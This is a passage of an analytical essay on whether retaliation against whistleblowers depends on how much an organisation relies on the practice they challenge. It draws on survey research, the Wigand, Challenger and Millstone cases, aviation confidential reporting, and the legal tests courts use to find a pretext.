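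### Seriousness is a poor substitute for dependence

Researchers have measured the seriousness of the wrongdoing far more often. Near and Miceli (1986) analyzed a 1980 Merit Systems Protection Board survey of federal employees, and their later study (1989) added the Board's 1983 survey. Edirisinghe and colleagues report that in both studies, employees who reported more serious wrongdoing tended to suffer more forms of retaliation. Retaliation was also associated with hostility from supervisors and top management.

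These studies probably agree partly because they use the same employees' answers. The 1980 survey covered 15 federal departments, so the 15 organizations in Miceli and Near's 1985 study are very probably the same ones.

In Rehg and colleagues' survey, the wrongdoing's seriousness and its direct effect on the whistleblower each predicted retaliation for women but not for men. (Edirisinghe and colleagues summarize the study as finding stronger associations for men, which does not match what Rehg and colleagues report about seriousness.) Dependence on a practice would not obviously produce this pattern, since the base would lose the same amount by stopping the practice whether a man or a woman had reported it.

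Another survey, *Type of wrongdoing and whistle-blowing* (Somers and Casal, 2011), found no link between the type of wrongdoing and the retaliation that management accountants experienced. The survey focused on financial fraud. The type of wrongdoing did affect how likely the accountants were to report it and how serious they thought it was. Somers and Casal measured retaliation with a single yes-or-no question, while some other researchers listed as many as 24 forms. A "yes" could mean an unpleasant remark or a dismissal, so the survey could have missed a difference in severity.

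Even where seriousness does predict retaliation, that does not tell us whether dependence does. Suppose dependence has a correlation of 0.3 with retaliation and seriousness has no effect of its own, but seriousness and dependence have a correlation of 0.6. Researchers who measure only seriousness will find a correlation with retaliation of

$$0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.18$$

A few hundred answers are enough to make this statistically significant, and the researchers may wrongly conclude that managers punish people for reporting serious wrongdoing. Conversely, if seriousness is the real cause, researchers who measure only the company's dependence on the wrongdoing will attribute some of the effect of seriousness to dependence.

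Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005), in *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, pooled 193 correlations from 26 samples totaling 18,781 people, covering intentions to report, actual reports and retaliation. Pooling makes an estimate more precise, but it cannot separate two causes when the original researchers measured only one.

Another difficulty is that these surveys cover government workplaces, where nearly every objection they record is peripheral. At the military base Rehg and colleagues studied, the wrongs were stealing, waste, mismanagement, safety problems, sexual harassment, illegal discrimination and other violations of the law. The federal surveys used much the same list. A base or a government department could stop most of these and carry on with its work, perhaps better than before. Dependence could have a large effect on retaliation in companies whose main product is in dispute,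 and researchers would still see little sign of it in government offices.

### What whistleblowers can and cannot tell researchers

Support for the whistleblower is the predictor that recurs most often. Edirisinghe and colleagues single out support from coworkers, supervisors and top management, and researchers found something similar at the military base and among the discrimination complainants.

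Part of this may be circular, because the supervisor who withdraws support is often the same person who writes the poor appraisal, and the employee may be describing one act as both a lack of support and retaliation. INFORMS reports that 15% of the people who suffered retaliation at the base named a poor performance appraisal and 14% named closer scrutiny by management. Either could also count as a lack of support.

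Dependence could also lead to retaliation partly by reducing support for the whistleblower. Colleagues whose bonuses come from the kettle have a reason to avoid the engineer who wants to withdraw it. If dependence does reduce support, a regression that includes both will underestimate the total effect of dependence, because it holds constant one of the things dependence changes.

Colleagues have other reasons for shunning someone. In an experiment described by Edirisinghe and colleagues, Curtis and colleagues (2021) gave Americans scenarios and asked whether they would ostracize the person involved. The organization's norms affected how participants judged the act morally and how much they liked the person, which affected their answers. Such ostracism may have nothing to do with what the company stands to lose.

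Timing is a problem for almost all of this research. Thirty of the 34 studies were cross-sectional, so researchers collected the answers at one point in time. An auditor who lost a promotion after reporting a practice may decide afterward that the company must have needed the practice badly. The survey would then show a correlation between perceived dependence and retaliation, although the retaliation had caused the perception. Four studies covered a longer period. Two of these followed companies' finances or governance, one interviewed some whistleblowers again, and one compared the federal surveys of 1980 and 1983. None of these designs would record how much an employee thought the organization depended on a practice before the employee objected to it.

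Managers' accounts are almost entirely missing from the 34 studies. Only two examined the perspective of those accused of wrongdoing, and one examined that of other people such as colleagues. *Understanding and responding to victimisation of whistleblowers* (Dussuyer, Smith and colleagues, 2018), an Australian study, draws on interviews with 36 whistleblowers and 21 people who handled reports, including investigators and hotline staff. Several of the people handling reports did not know what had happened to the whistleblowers afterwards, so they could not confirm or contradict the claims of mistreatment.

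All the whistleblowers had left the organizations they reported, but Dussuyer and colleagues could not clearly establish when, so it is not known how many left because of retaliation. They also warn that the sample is probably unrepresentative. A hotline company contacted 250 people for them, and only 12 took part.

Company records could settle some of this. Researchers with access could use sales figures and project budgets from before a complaint to estimate what ending the disputed practice would have cost, then use personnel files to see what happened to the employee. Companies have an obvious reason to withhold these records, and the more they depend on the practice, the stronger that reason is.

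### Have laws reduced retaliation?

If managers weigh the consequences of punishing whistleblowers, retaliation should fall after a new law against it, but the evidence that it does is weak. Near and colleagues concluded in 1993 that legal procedures seemed ineffective, based on three comparisons. The first compared federal employees before and after a legal change intended to encourage whistleblowing, and the second compared states with and without whistleblower statutes. The third looked at people whose jobs require them to report wrongdoing. They were protected by their organizations' own procedures but not by law, and they fared better.

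Each comparison has a weakness. Other things in the federal government changed along with the law, and states that pass such statutes may have had more retaliation before they passed them. People whose job is to report wrongdoing probably report a lot of embezzlement, which employers want to hear about. They may be treated better as much because of what they report as because of the procedures that protect them.

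The later federal surveys also show little improvement. According to *Blowing The Whistle*, employees in 2010 had more training about their protections than in 1992, and fewer of them saw wrongdoing. Yet about a third of those who thought others had identified them as the source of a report still perceived threats or reprisals. The protections may have helped even so, because the rate could stay the same if better protection encouraged people to report riskier things. Training may also teach employees to recognize as reprisal what they would once have blamed on a bad manager.

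None of the people Dussuyer and colleagues interviewed, on either side, thought that Australian law effectively prevented reprisals. However, most of the reports concerned workplace grievances such as bullying and harassment, which mostly fall outside Australia's legal definitions of whistleblowing, so the law could not have protected many of the people who made them. In South Korea, Park and colleagues (2020) found that support from government agencies and charities did not significantly reduce bullying by colleagues, but their study had fewer than 100 respondents.

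These results are all averages over every kind of report. A law could work well for employees who report embezzlement and do nothing for those who object to the product that brings in most of the company's revenue, and the average would not show the difference. To detect it, researchers would have to measure how much each company depends on what the employee challenged.

Mechtenberg and colleagues, whose experiment showed that easy protection encourages meritless reports, also tested stricter rules in the laboratory, where they could change the rules and keep everything else the same. Their 2017 working paper describes four main versions of a game in which an employer may misbehave, an employee may report it and a prosecutor may investigate. The first version offers no protection, and the second protects anyone who reports. The third protects employees only if the report leads to an investigation,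 and people behaved much as they did in the second. The fourth protects employees only if an investigation confirms the misbehavior. Compared with protecting everyone who reports, this rule led to far fewer false reports, better decisions by prosecutors and less misbehavior by employers.

The experiment cannot show whether a law stops retaliation, because the employer in the game cannot dismiss a protected employee. Real employers can, though they may be penalized for it years later. In a case that Mechtenberg and colleagues cite, a German geriatric nurse correctly reported fraud by her employer and lost her job. Several German courts refused to reverse the dismissal before the European Court of Human Rights ruled in her favor.

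The strict rule, which protects only employees who turn out to be right, also suits some objections better than others. An investigator can usually establish whether an accountant falsified an invoice. An engineer who warns that a product may one day cause a fire has no comparable proof until a fire happens, and the rule would leave that engineer unprotected until then.

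## What happened when employees in other industries challenged the main product or schedule?

Surveys seldom record what an employer stood to lose, or whether a punishment came before or after an outside report. Records from court cases and official inquiries often include these details, because companies have to hand over memos and managers have to testify. Jeffrey Wigand's dispute with a tobacco company, Roger Boisjoly's with a rocket manufacturer and George Galatis's with a nuclear power company all left such records.

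### Jeffrey Wigand and Brown & Williamson

Wigand, a biochemist, became head of research at Brown & Williamson, the third-largest American tobacco company, in January 1989. According to Brenner's *The Man Who Knew Too Much* (1996), he earned $300,000 a year, ran a department of 243 people and hoped to develop a less harmful cigarette.

Nine months later Wigand attended a meeting in Vancouver where research heads from the parent company's tobacco businesses discussed how to reduce the risks of smoking. He says the minutes ran to about 15 pages until a company lawyer, Kendrick Wells, asked him to approve a three-page version. Wells testified that the chief executive had assigned Wigand to revise them. In 60 Minutes' *Jeffrey Wigand Ph.D* (1996), a CBS television report, Wigand said the subject worried the lawyers because selling a "safer" cigarette would concede that the company's other cigarettes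 were unsafe, and smokers could use that in court. He also said this was why Thomas Sandefur, the company's president, refused to hear any more about a safer cigarette. Lawyers for Sandefur and the company called his account false.

Wigand's objection was a core one, even though he did not ask the company to stop selling cigarettes, because agreeing with him would have weakened the company's legal defense of almost everything it sold.

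Wigand says a dispute over something much smaller ended his career at the company. Late in 1992 he read a federal toxicology report linking coumarin, a sweet flavoring, to tumors in rats and mice. The company had taken coumarin out of its cigarettes but still used it in Sir Walter Raleigh, a pipe tobacco. Wigand wrote to Sandefur, insisting that the company remove it at once. By Wigand's account, Sandefur decided to keep using it while the company looked for a substitute, because removing it would hurt sales.

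Pipe tobacco was a side product for a cigarette company, so Near and Miceli's argument would predict a mild response to Wigand's objection. But the company was already unhappy with him. His appraisals were good for three years and poor in the fourth. In the summer of 1992, before Wigand read the toxicology report, a senior executive put him on notice, reportedly for being difficult to work with and talking too much. Sandefur became chief executive in January 1993, and the company dismissed Wigand on March 24.

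Wigand says Brown & Williamson told him he was dismissed for communicating badly and performing poorly. The Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firm Chief Lied, Scientist Says* reports that the company's lawyer gave different reasons in 1996, saying Wigand had been "less than truthful" and abusive to co-workers. Brenner, who largely sympathizes with Wigand, describes him as prickly and irascible, and quotes him insulting Sandefur's intelligence. A company might dismiss a research director like that without any dispute over cigarettes. No court established why the company dismissed him, so the dismissal counts as alleged retaliation.

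Wigand then complained to a friend at the company about his severance terms. The company sued him for breach of contract and cut off his severance pay and his health insurance, which one of his daughters needed for expensive daily care. It restored the benefits after he signed a stricter, lifelong confidentiality agreement.

While he worked at Brown & Williamson, Wigand took his complaints to its executives. In 1994, after notifying the company, he spoke to investigators from the Food and Drug Administration. In August 1995 he recorded an interview with CBS, which held it back for months because its lawyers feared a lawsuit for inducing him to break his confidentiality agreement. Brown & Williamson sued Wigand for giving the interview, and a Kentucky court ordered him to keep certain information secret. He disclosed some of it anyway when he testified for the state of Mississippi, which was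 suing tobacco companies over the cost of treating smokers (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *Kentucky court gags tobacco researcher, Mississippi court orders him to testify*, 1995).

The company's investigators also compiled a 500-page dossier on Wigand's private life and past jobs, and a public relations consultant passed the allegations to journalists. The Wall Street Journal checked the main ones and found the evidence for many "scanty or contradictory". Some were untrue, including the claim that he had pleaded guilty to shoplifting. Gordon Smith, a lawyer for the company, insisted that the dossier contained no material inaccuracies.

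Brown & Williamson itself connected this later treatment to Wigand's disclosures by suing over the interview. People can still disagree about whether enforcing a contract is retaliation. The treatment also seems to have backfired, which is consistent with the cost model. Wigand told Brenner that he would probably have found another job and gone away if the company had left him alone. Don Hewitt, the executive producer of *60 Minutes*, was at first inclined to believe the allegations against Wigand, but heard them so often that he decided to make the campaign part of the broadcast.

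Brown & Williamson kept selling cigarettes. In January 1996 Smith said that the company no longer used coumarin and that its past use of it had been entirely safe. A settlement in June 1997 freed Wigand from the industry's lawsuits, according to PBS's *Former Vice President, Brown & Williamson Tobacco*. In 2006 a federal judge found that the major cigarette makers had for decades misled Americans about the dangers of smoking. CancerNetwork's *Big Tobacco Conspired to Lie About Smoking Risks* lists Brown & Williamson among the companies the judge ordered to stop using words such as "light" and "low tar". An appeals court later upheld only part of the ruling.

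### Roger Boisjoly and the Challenger launch

Morton Thiokol built the solid rocket boosters for NASA's space shuttle. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the sections of each booster, and on some flights hot gas had leaked past them. Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, inspected the damage after an especially cold launch in January 1985. Six months before the Challenger accident, he warned his managers in a memo of "a catastrophe of the highest order", according to *40 years after Challenger* from The Public's Radio. He was a member of Thiokol's task force on the seals.

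On January 27, 1986, forecasters expected it to be about 26°F when Challenger launched the next morning. That evening, Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest previous launch. Thiokol's managers asked for a break to talk privately, then recommended launching although their engineers still objected. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, and all seven astronauts died. The Presidential Commission that investigated concluded that the managers had changed their position to accommodate a major customer.

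Waiting for a warmer day would have caused NASA little disruption, and it had already postponed the launch that day because of wind. But the engineers' reason for waiting applied to every cold day, so a 53°F limit would have disrupted the schedule each winter. According to testimony, Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's manager for the boosters, asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol depended on NASA for the booster contract, so the engineers' objection threatened their company's relationship with its customer as well as the shuttle's schedule.

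Thiokol's managers overruled Boisjoly that night, but he does not describe any punishment for objecting. In the Online Ethics Center's *Post-Disaster Treatment*, he says the first sign of a split with management came during preparations for his testimony in February. He then gave a member of the Commission a packet of internal memos and publicly contradicted a senior Thiokol manager. The company sent him home to Utah while the investigation continued elsewhere. He says that from mid-March it kept him away from NASA and from the main work of redesigning the joint, on the orders of Ed Garrison, president of its aerospace group. His managers still asked him for technical information and told him how important he was to the redesign.

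On May 1, Boisjoly says, Garrison rebuked him for airing the company's dirty laundry, though he also told the engineers to keep telling the truth. The next day Boisjoly and Allan McDonald, a colleague who had also opposed the launch, told the Commission that Thiokol had moved them to jobs that involved no contact with NASA. More than 30 senators protested, and NASA's inspector general opened an investigation.

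Garrison denied that Thiokol had meant to punish the engineers or that NASA had anything to do with the transfers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Thiokol Aide Denies Pair Were Punished*. After meeting him, Senator Donald Riegle concluded that the company was "very sensitive" about its relationship with NASA and wanted no friction. If so, Garrison could have been sincere, because a manager can move someone away from an angry customer without wishing to punish them. But Thiokol's chairman, Charles Locke, had told the Wall Street Journal that things would be different once the inquiry closed, because the company paid people to do productive work, not to go around "gossiping". Two senators said this remark particularly upset them.

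McDonald told the Presidential Commission that NASA's Mulloy had asked him, in an unfriendly voice, why he was giving the Commission information without first going through his own management and NASA. Mulloy remembered asking instead why McDonald had not told his managers about his concerns before the launch.

Thiokol restored the two men to their former positions, but Boisjoly considered this superficial. He found the atmosphere hostile, took leave in July 1986 and did not return. The transfers are alleged retaliation because Thiokol denied that motive.

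Boisjoly objected to the same joints before and after the accident, but by his account Thiokol began isolating him only after he gave evidence to investigators. While his objections stayed internal, Thiokol could protect the launch schedule just by rejecting them. Once outsiders could act on what he knew, the company had a reason to keep him away from its customer. It still needed his expertise, which may be why it isolated him instead of dismissing him.

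The accident grounded the shuttles for more than two and a half years and led NASA and Thiokol to redesign the joint, after objections inside the company had failed.

### George Galatis and the Millstone reactor

A nuclear plant has to shut down periodically to replace some of its fuel. The used fuel goes into a pool of water, which has to carry away the heat the fuel still gives off. The safety documents for Millstone Unit 1 in Connecticut described a normal refueling as moving about a third of the fuel to the pool. In practice, workers routinely moved all of it, sometimes sooner after shutdown than the plant's rules allowed, which put much more heat into the pool.

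The practice also shortened each refueling shutdown by about two weeks, according to press reports at the time. Replacement electricity cost the owner, Northeast Utilities, about $500,000 a day, so the shorter shutdown saved roughly $7 million each time. The company could have given up these savings and kept running the reactor.

Galatis, a senior engineer, began raising the problem inside the company in 1992. According to Time's *Nuclear Warriors*, a manager received two memos in March 1994 that backed Galatis, criticized the utility's slow response and suggested rewarding him for working within the system. Managers set up another task force but did not modify the cooling system. They agreed to move the fuel in stages during that spring's refueling, but they still moved all of it.

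In August 1995 Galatis and a citizens' group petitioned the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors. They alleged that Northeast Utilities had knowingly violated Unit 1's license for about 20 years and had used false statements to obtain earlier changes to it (NRC, 1996). They asked the NRC to reject the company's request for another change, which concerned refueling. Northeast Utilities considered it safe to empty the whole reactor during refueling, and many other American plants did the same. The NRC's own inspectors at the site had not realized that this practice was inconsistent with the plant's safety documents.

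Galatis alleged that the company gave him a worse appraisal and that colleagues fell silent when he entered a room. Another NRC document describes the company's treatment of two employees whose names are blacked out, one of whom may be Galatis. Both appear to have championed safety issues in the two years before the company demoted them in a reorganization, though neither lost pay immediately. The review supported a finding of discrimination. It shows that the company's conduct toward staff who raised safety issues was a problem, but it does not establish what happened to Galatis.

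All three Millstone reactors were shut by the end of March 1996, and the NRC required the company to show that they complied with their licenses before restarting them. In 1998 the NRC was still overseeing Unit 2, which had no fuel in its reactor (NRC 1998). Nuclear Engineering International reports that Northeast Utilities brought in managers from other power companies and decided on economic grounds never to restart Unit 1. By resisting a change that would have cost about $7 million per refueling, the company ended up with a far more expensive shutdown, although the NRC's demands also reflected problems unrelated to Galatis's complaint.

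### A small change and a costly admission

Wigand, Boisjoly and Galatis each asked for a change that would have been much less damaging than admitting the reason for it. Brown & Williamson could have sold pipe tobacco without coumarin, NASA could have waited for a warmer day, and Northeast Utilities could have spent two more weeks on each refueling. But to agree, their managers might have had to admit that cigarettes were harmful, that the boosters were unsafe in cold weather, or that the plant had violated its license for years.

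When a company stops a practice, it can therefore also be harmed by what it admits in explaining why. Researchers who measured dependence by Sir Walter Raleigh's share of sales would have missed most of what Brown & Williamson feared. But counting this harm makes the dependence argument harder to refute, because after a company punishes an employee, researchers can nearly always think of some larger interest that an admission would have threatened. They would have to estimate the harm from an admission before finding out how the company treated the employee, for example by counting the pending lawsuits that depended on the same fact.

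### Confidential reporting in aviation

Airlines depend on flying as much as tobacco companies depend on cigarettes. Yet pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others send about 100,000 reports a year about hazards in American aviation to NASA's confidential reporting system.

The system began after a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain in December 1974, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood the instructions for the descent. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn those at other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, started a reporting program in 1975. Many pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licenses, so NASA took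 over collecting the reports in 1976.

A pilot who has descended too early, for example, describes the event on a form and sends it to NASA. Analysts may call the pilot for details. They then remove anything that could identify the pilot and return the part of the form with the pilot's name, stamped with the date. If the hazard is urgent, they alert the FAA or another organization that can fix it.

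The FAA may not use the report to punish the pilot, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of the violation some other way, such as from radar data, it can still record the violation. But it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot reported within ten days, did not act deliberately and has had a clean record for the past five years, among other conditions.

This immunity gives people a reason to report that Galatis did not have when he petitioned the NRC. The immunity does not stop an airline from dismissing a pilot, but the airline usually cannot learn from NASA who wrote a report. Thiokol knew who had handed over its memos.

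NASA is neutral in this system because it neither employs the pilots nor profits from their flights. In the Challenger dispute, NASA was the customer waiting for the launch, and the engineers' managers had reason to worry about upsetting it. Whether an organization is a safe place to send complaints can therefore depend on the industry they come from.

The remedies are also cheap compared with stopping flights. After a report, the FAA might redraw a chart, reword an instruction or repaint a runway marking, and every airline can keep flying. A report about a core activity therefore poses little threat to the airline, which has little reason to find out who wrote it. Because immunity, a neutral recipient and cheap remedies come together, we can't tell from this system how much each one protects people who report. The system also doesn't measure how often airlines retaliate.

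Reports about a whole aircraft model are a harder test of confidential reporting. In late 2018, after a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, several American pilots filed reports about the model with NASA. Some said its nose had dropped unexpectedly, and others said the manual did not properly explain its systems. Confidential reporting protected the pilots by keeping them anonymous, but it gave them no power to ground the aircraft, and airlines flew the MAX until a second crash in March 2019. The pilots also worked for airlines, which could fly other models and had far less to lose than Boeing. A Boeing engineer who raised the same concerns with managers would not have had the same anonymity.

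### What famous cases cannot show

Wigand's story became a Hollywood film, and ethics courses teach Boisjoly's. People remember both men partly because their employers allegedly retaliated. If Brown & Williamson had accepted Wigand's objection and removed the coumarin, there would have been no lawsuit and probably no film. Famous cases can therefore show how retaliation works but not how often it happens.

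Famous cases can also make dependence look important when it is not. Suppose 1,000 employees object to their company's main product and 1,000 to a side product, and managers punish 100 in each group. Journalists find disputes about main products more interesting, so they cover 20 of the punished employees in the first group and one in the second. Of the 21 famous cases, 20 involve a main product, although the risk of punishment was 10% in both groups. A list of famous whistleblowers would look like strong support for Near and Miceli even if they were wrong.

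Famous cases also tend to involve employees whom later events supported. A shuttle exploded, a judge ruled against the cigarette makers and a regulator kept a power plant closed. Engineers who predicted disasters that never came are mostly forgotten, and some of their managers may have had good reason to overrule them. Managers have to respond to an objection before anyone knows whether it is right.

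Comparisons within a single case are more reliable because they do not depend on how the case became famous. They include how Thiokol treated Boisjoly before and after he testified, and how companies treated colleagues who had the same information but said less. Boisjoly says that Thiokol promoted some people who had remained silent. Wigand says he asked Brown & Williamson's toxicologist for a memo supporting him on coumarin, and the toxicologist refused. Brenner suggests that the toxicologist, who declined to comment, may have feared for his job.

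## Could something other than dependence explain the retaliation?

The kettle company's managers might punish the engineer who objected to the kettle for reasons unrelated to how much the kettle earns. The engineer may have gone to a newspaper, accused the chief executive, or broken a rule that the company enforces against everyone. Any of these could leave core objectors worse off than peripheral ones, which Near and Miceli also expect. To choose between the explanations, we need cases in which they imply different outcomes.

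### A challenge to managers' authority

An employee who objects to a decision questions managers' right to make it, whatever the decision is about. Near and Miceli themselves write that a complaint challenges the authority structure on which any organization runs, and that condoning the challenge may lead to chaos. Weinstein's article *Bureaucratic Opposition* (1977), which preceded the book of the same name, compares companies to authoritarian states because employees have no free speech, no right to a trial and no part in making the rules. Managers also cannot safely buy off a dissenter, since others may then disobey in the hope of a similar reward.

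If managers retaliate to defend their authority, how an employee objects should matter more than what the objection is about. An engineer who circulates a petition against a side product would be in more danger than one who quietly questions the product the company depends on. Under the dependence argument, the reverse should be true. Wigand's dispute over pipe tobacco fits the authority explanation fairly well, because he insisted that a superior change a side product.

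But managers who punished every challenge would lose useful information. Wellman, Mayer and colleagues (2016) cite an estimate that employees' complaints uncovered about 20% of the internal fraud cases detected in 2014. Authority also does not easily explain why the internal auditors in Miceli and Near's survey suffered more retaliation when stopping the practice they reported would have hurt performance, since criticizing is part of every auditor's job. Weinstein's evidence comes from newspapers and conversations, including with a class of 29 evening students, 26 of whom had come across such opposition at work. This suggests that opposition is common, but it does not show why managers punish it.

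### Going public

A company may tolerate criticism in a meeting that it would not tolerate in a newspaper. Publicity can bring lawsuits and drive customers away, and managers may feel betrayed. If going public is what provokes retaliation, an engineer who tells a journalist about the toaster should fare worse than one who tells only the boss about the kettle. Boisjoly's case supports this explanation, since by his account the isolation began only after he testified.

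Court cases give less support to the idea that reporting outside the company explains the retaliation. *Empirical Data Supports Efforts to Reform Internal Corporate Whistleblower Protections* examines 102 American retaliation cases. In 91% of them the whistleblower had reported only inside the company, in 5% only to the government, and in 4% to both. Employees who report only internally can therefore suffer retaliation, but these figures alone do not show whether reporting outside adds to the risk, because most people report internally.

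*Whistleblowing as a protracted process* (Vandekerckhove and Phillips, 2017) describes Australian surveys in which 90% of whistleblowing by public employees stayed internal. Suppose the same were true of American companies, and the 102 cases came from 1,000 employees who reported something. Then about 93 of the 900 internal reporters (10%) and about 9 of the 100 others (9%) would have a case. This rough check mixes two countries and leaves out people who never sued, but it gives no sign that outside reporters ran a greater risk.

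Retaliation can also cause an employee to take a concern outside the company. Vandekerckhove and Phillips analyzed 868 cases from a British advice line and found that people generally raised a concern internally two or three times before going outside, if they went outside at all. They also quote Rothschild and Miethe, who concluded from interviews that managers' efforts to discredit an employee often turned that person into a persistent opponent.

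### The rank of the accused and the position of the objector

An employee who accuses the chief executive offends someone who can dismiss them. Accusing a junior manager may not be much safer. Weinstein notes that senior officials have often approved the people under attack, want to avoid publicity, and may fear legal trouble if they side with the employee. Dworkin and Baucus (1998) studied 33 legal cases of employees dismissed for whistleblowing. Vandekerckhove and Phillips report that most of the internal whistleblowers in these cases had complained directly to managers involved in the wrongdoing. Those managers had a personal reason to silence them, however much the company depended on the practice.

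The rank of the person behind a practice and the company's dependence on it often go together, but not always. An employee who objects to a chief executive's pet project could face retaliation even if the project earns nothing and the company could easily drop it. A factory, meanwhile, may depend on a maintenance shortcut that only a junior supervisor has approved. If rank alone matters, reporting that shortcut should be fairly safe.

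Managers may also retaliate against whoever is easiest to punish, such as an employee with low status and no allies. Near and Miceli included this in their own model as Proposition 8a, but it becomes a rival explanation if the company's dependence on the practice explains nothing further. Where companies assign their most valued staff to the main product, as they often do, this explanation predicts that employees who challenge the core business will be treated better than those who challenge something peripheral.

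*Antecedents and Outcomes of Retaliation Against Whistleblowers*, which surveyed a military base, and Parmerlee and colleagues' survey of discrimination complainants gave this explanation mixed support. In a Norwegian study summarized by Vandekerckhove and Phillips, Skivenes and Trygstad (2010) found little support for a power model among public employees. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran concluded from their pooled data that the context of a report might predict retaliation best. An employee's rank may still matter indirectly, since in the British cases it seemed to affect whom people thought they could report to and how those recipients first responded.

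### Managers' emotions and the organization's norms

The explanations so far treat managers as people who calculate or defend a position. Sumanth and colleagues also consider what managers think and feel. They argue that managers retaliate more readily when an accusation threatens their self-image, their group, or a system they believe in. The threat arouses moral emotions such as anger. It also encourages moral disengagement, in which managers persuade themselves that the usual moral rules do not apply in this case.

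Suppose the engineer tells the manager who designed the toaster that it starts fires. The manager may take this as an accusation of carelessness, decide that the engineer is a troublemaker, and feel justified in blocking a promotion. The company could lose a good engineer to protect a product it hardly needs. Financial dependence alone doesn't easily explain such a case, or why managers would go on punishing someone after the company has fixed the fault, although they might do this to deter others. Sumanth and colleagues propose this emotional explanation as theory, and testing it would require knowing what managers felt before they acted, which personnel files seldom record.

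Another explanation is that power works through shared norms about what a normal, loyal employee is like, rather than as a resource that one side has more of. Kenny and Gaffney (2025), in *When whistleblower retaliation backfires*, note that the resource view dominates research on retaliation. Someone who breaks the norms loses credibility, and colleagues may help exclude them without orders from above. The pressure can make the employee anxious or angry, which others take as a sign of instability. Employees who are attached to the organization may even come to doubt themselves. Near and Miceli cite case studies in which most corporate whistleblowers considered themselves very loyal and complained internally first.

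In this view, retaliation should depend on what the objection offends. If the kettle company began as a toaster maker and its staff still take pride in the toasters, the engineer who calls the toaster dangerous may face more hostility than the one who criticizes the kettle, even though kettle sales pay everyone's wages. Prejudice should matter too, because colleagues may find it easier to distrust someone they already regard as an outsider.

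Kenny and Gaffney study Chris Smalls, a Black manager at an Amazon warehouse who became a whistleblower. A senior executive proposed making Smalls the face of the whole union-organizing movement, which caused public outrage when it leaked. Amazon maintained that it had dismissed him for breaking quarantine rules. The executive's proposal may have been an attempt to exploit prejudice, but it may also have been a calculation about a union that might raise the company's costs. Both explanations can be true of one case, because employers can use norms to protect a practice they depend on.

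### The employer's explanation

An employer may have dismissed someone for the reason it gave. Companies have good reason to protect trade secrets and customers' data, and an employee can be right about a danger and still have broken a reasonable rule. The employee's objection may also be unfounded. An engineer who keeps reopening a question that competent colleagues have investigated takes time from other work, and managers may lose confidence in that engineer's judgment without wanting to hide anything. Some employees complain because they expect to lose their jobs anyway.

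If a company dismisses employees for breaking confidentiality rules, as the employer claims, the result can be the same pattern that dependence would produce. Documents about a main product are usually more confidential than documents about a side product, so people who object to the main product may be more likely to break the rules while gathering evidence. Suppose that 30% of people who object to the main product copy restricted files, compared with 5% of people who object to a side product, and that the company dismisses 40% of all employees who copy such files, whether or not they have objected to anything. It would dismiss 12% of the first group and 2% of the second, a sixfold difference, without retaliating against anyone.

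If a company forbids staff to discuss safety with any outsider, it can truthfully say that an employee who did so broke a rule, but the rule may exist to prevent objections. We then have to ask why the company wrote the rule, as well as whether it applied the rule fairly.

### How courts and researchers look for a pretext

American courts often assess retaliation claims with a three-step method from *McDonnell Douglas v. Green*, a 1973 Supreme Court discrimination case. The employee first shows that they made a legally protected complaint, that the employer then harmed them, and that the facts suggest a link. The employer must then give a legitimate reason for its action. Finally, the employee tries to show that this reason is a pretext, meaning that it conceals the real one.

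A dismissal a week after a complaint looks more suspicious than one two years later. In *Clark County School District v. Breeden* (2001), the Supreme Court held that a gap of 20 months did not by itself suggest any causal link, and that going ahead with a transfer the employer was already considering is no evidence of retaliation. Similarly, the warning Wigand received before the coumarin dispute weakens the case that he was fired over coumarin, but not the case that he was fired over the earlier dispute about a safer cigarette. A long gap doesn't rule out retaliation, because an employer may wait for a better excuse.

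If other employees broke the same rule as the dismissed employee and kept their jobs, the breach probably does not explain the dismissal. The comparison works only if the breaches were equally serious and the employees held similar positions. It is hard to make for the head of a research department, who may have no counterpart in the company.

Courts look at whether the employer's stated reason is true, whether it appears in records made before the complaint, and whether it has changed. A change like the one in Brown & Williamson's reasons for dismissing Wigand raises suspicion, but an employer may also give a mild reason at first to spare the employee embarrassment.

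Many dismissals have more than one cause. In *Mt. Healthy v. Doyle* (1977), a school board declined to renew the contract of a teacher who had told a radio station about a memo on staff dress and had made obscene gestures at students. The Supreme Court held that the board could avoid liability by showing that it would have made the same decision without the call to the radio station. Some whistleblower laws are stricter with employers. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects employees of public companies who report fraud, the employee has to show only that the report contributed to the dismissal, and the employer then needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. The Court confirmed in *Murray v. UBS* (2024) that the employee does not have to prove a retaliatory motive.

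A ruling under such a law can establish retaliation without settling why managers minded the objection. To test the dependence argument, researchers would have to compare core and peripheral objectors separately with employees who had not objected. In an invented example, a company finds that 70 employees have mishandled confidential files. Of the 50 who had never objected to anything, it dismisses 10, or 20%. It dismisses 2 of the 10 who had objected to a side product, also 20%, but 6 of the 10 who had objected to the main product, or 60%. If the breaches were equally serious, the company seems to be punishing core objections specifically, although at the 20% rate 2 of those 6 employees would have lost their jobs anyway.

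### Does dependence work through the other factors?

Defenders of Near and Miceli can reply that some of these rival explanations describe how dependence leads to retaliation. Because the company depends on its core practice, top managers usually run it, so an employee who objects to it will usually be accusing someone powerful.

Suppose that 80% of core objections and 20% of peripheral ones implicate top managers, who punish half of the employees who accuse them. The rest implicate junior managers, who punish a tenth. The company then punishes 42% of core objectors (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%) and 18% of peripheral ones. Dependence would have no effect among objectors who accused managers of the same rank, but core objectors would still be more than twice as likely to be punished overall. An employee deciding whether to speak up would therefore be right to worry about how much the company depends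 on the practice.

The reply also applies to disclosure and emotions. Employees may report outside the company because they think it needs the practice too much to stop it, and a threat to a manager's main achievement probably provokes more anger. Sumanth and colleagues present their own account as building on the explanation from power and dependence. The reply is weaker when an employer would have dismissed anyone for the same misconduct, or when managers punish all defiance alike.

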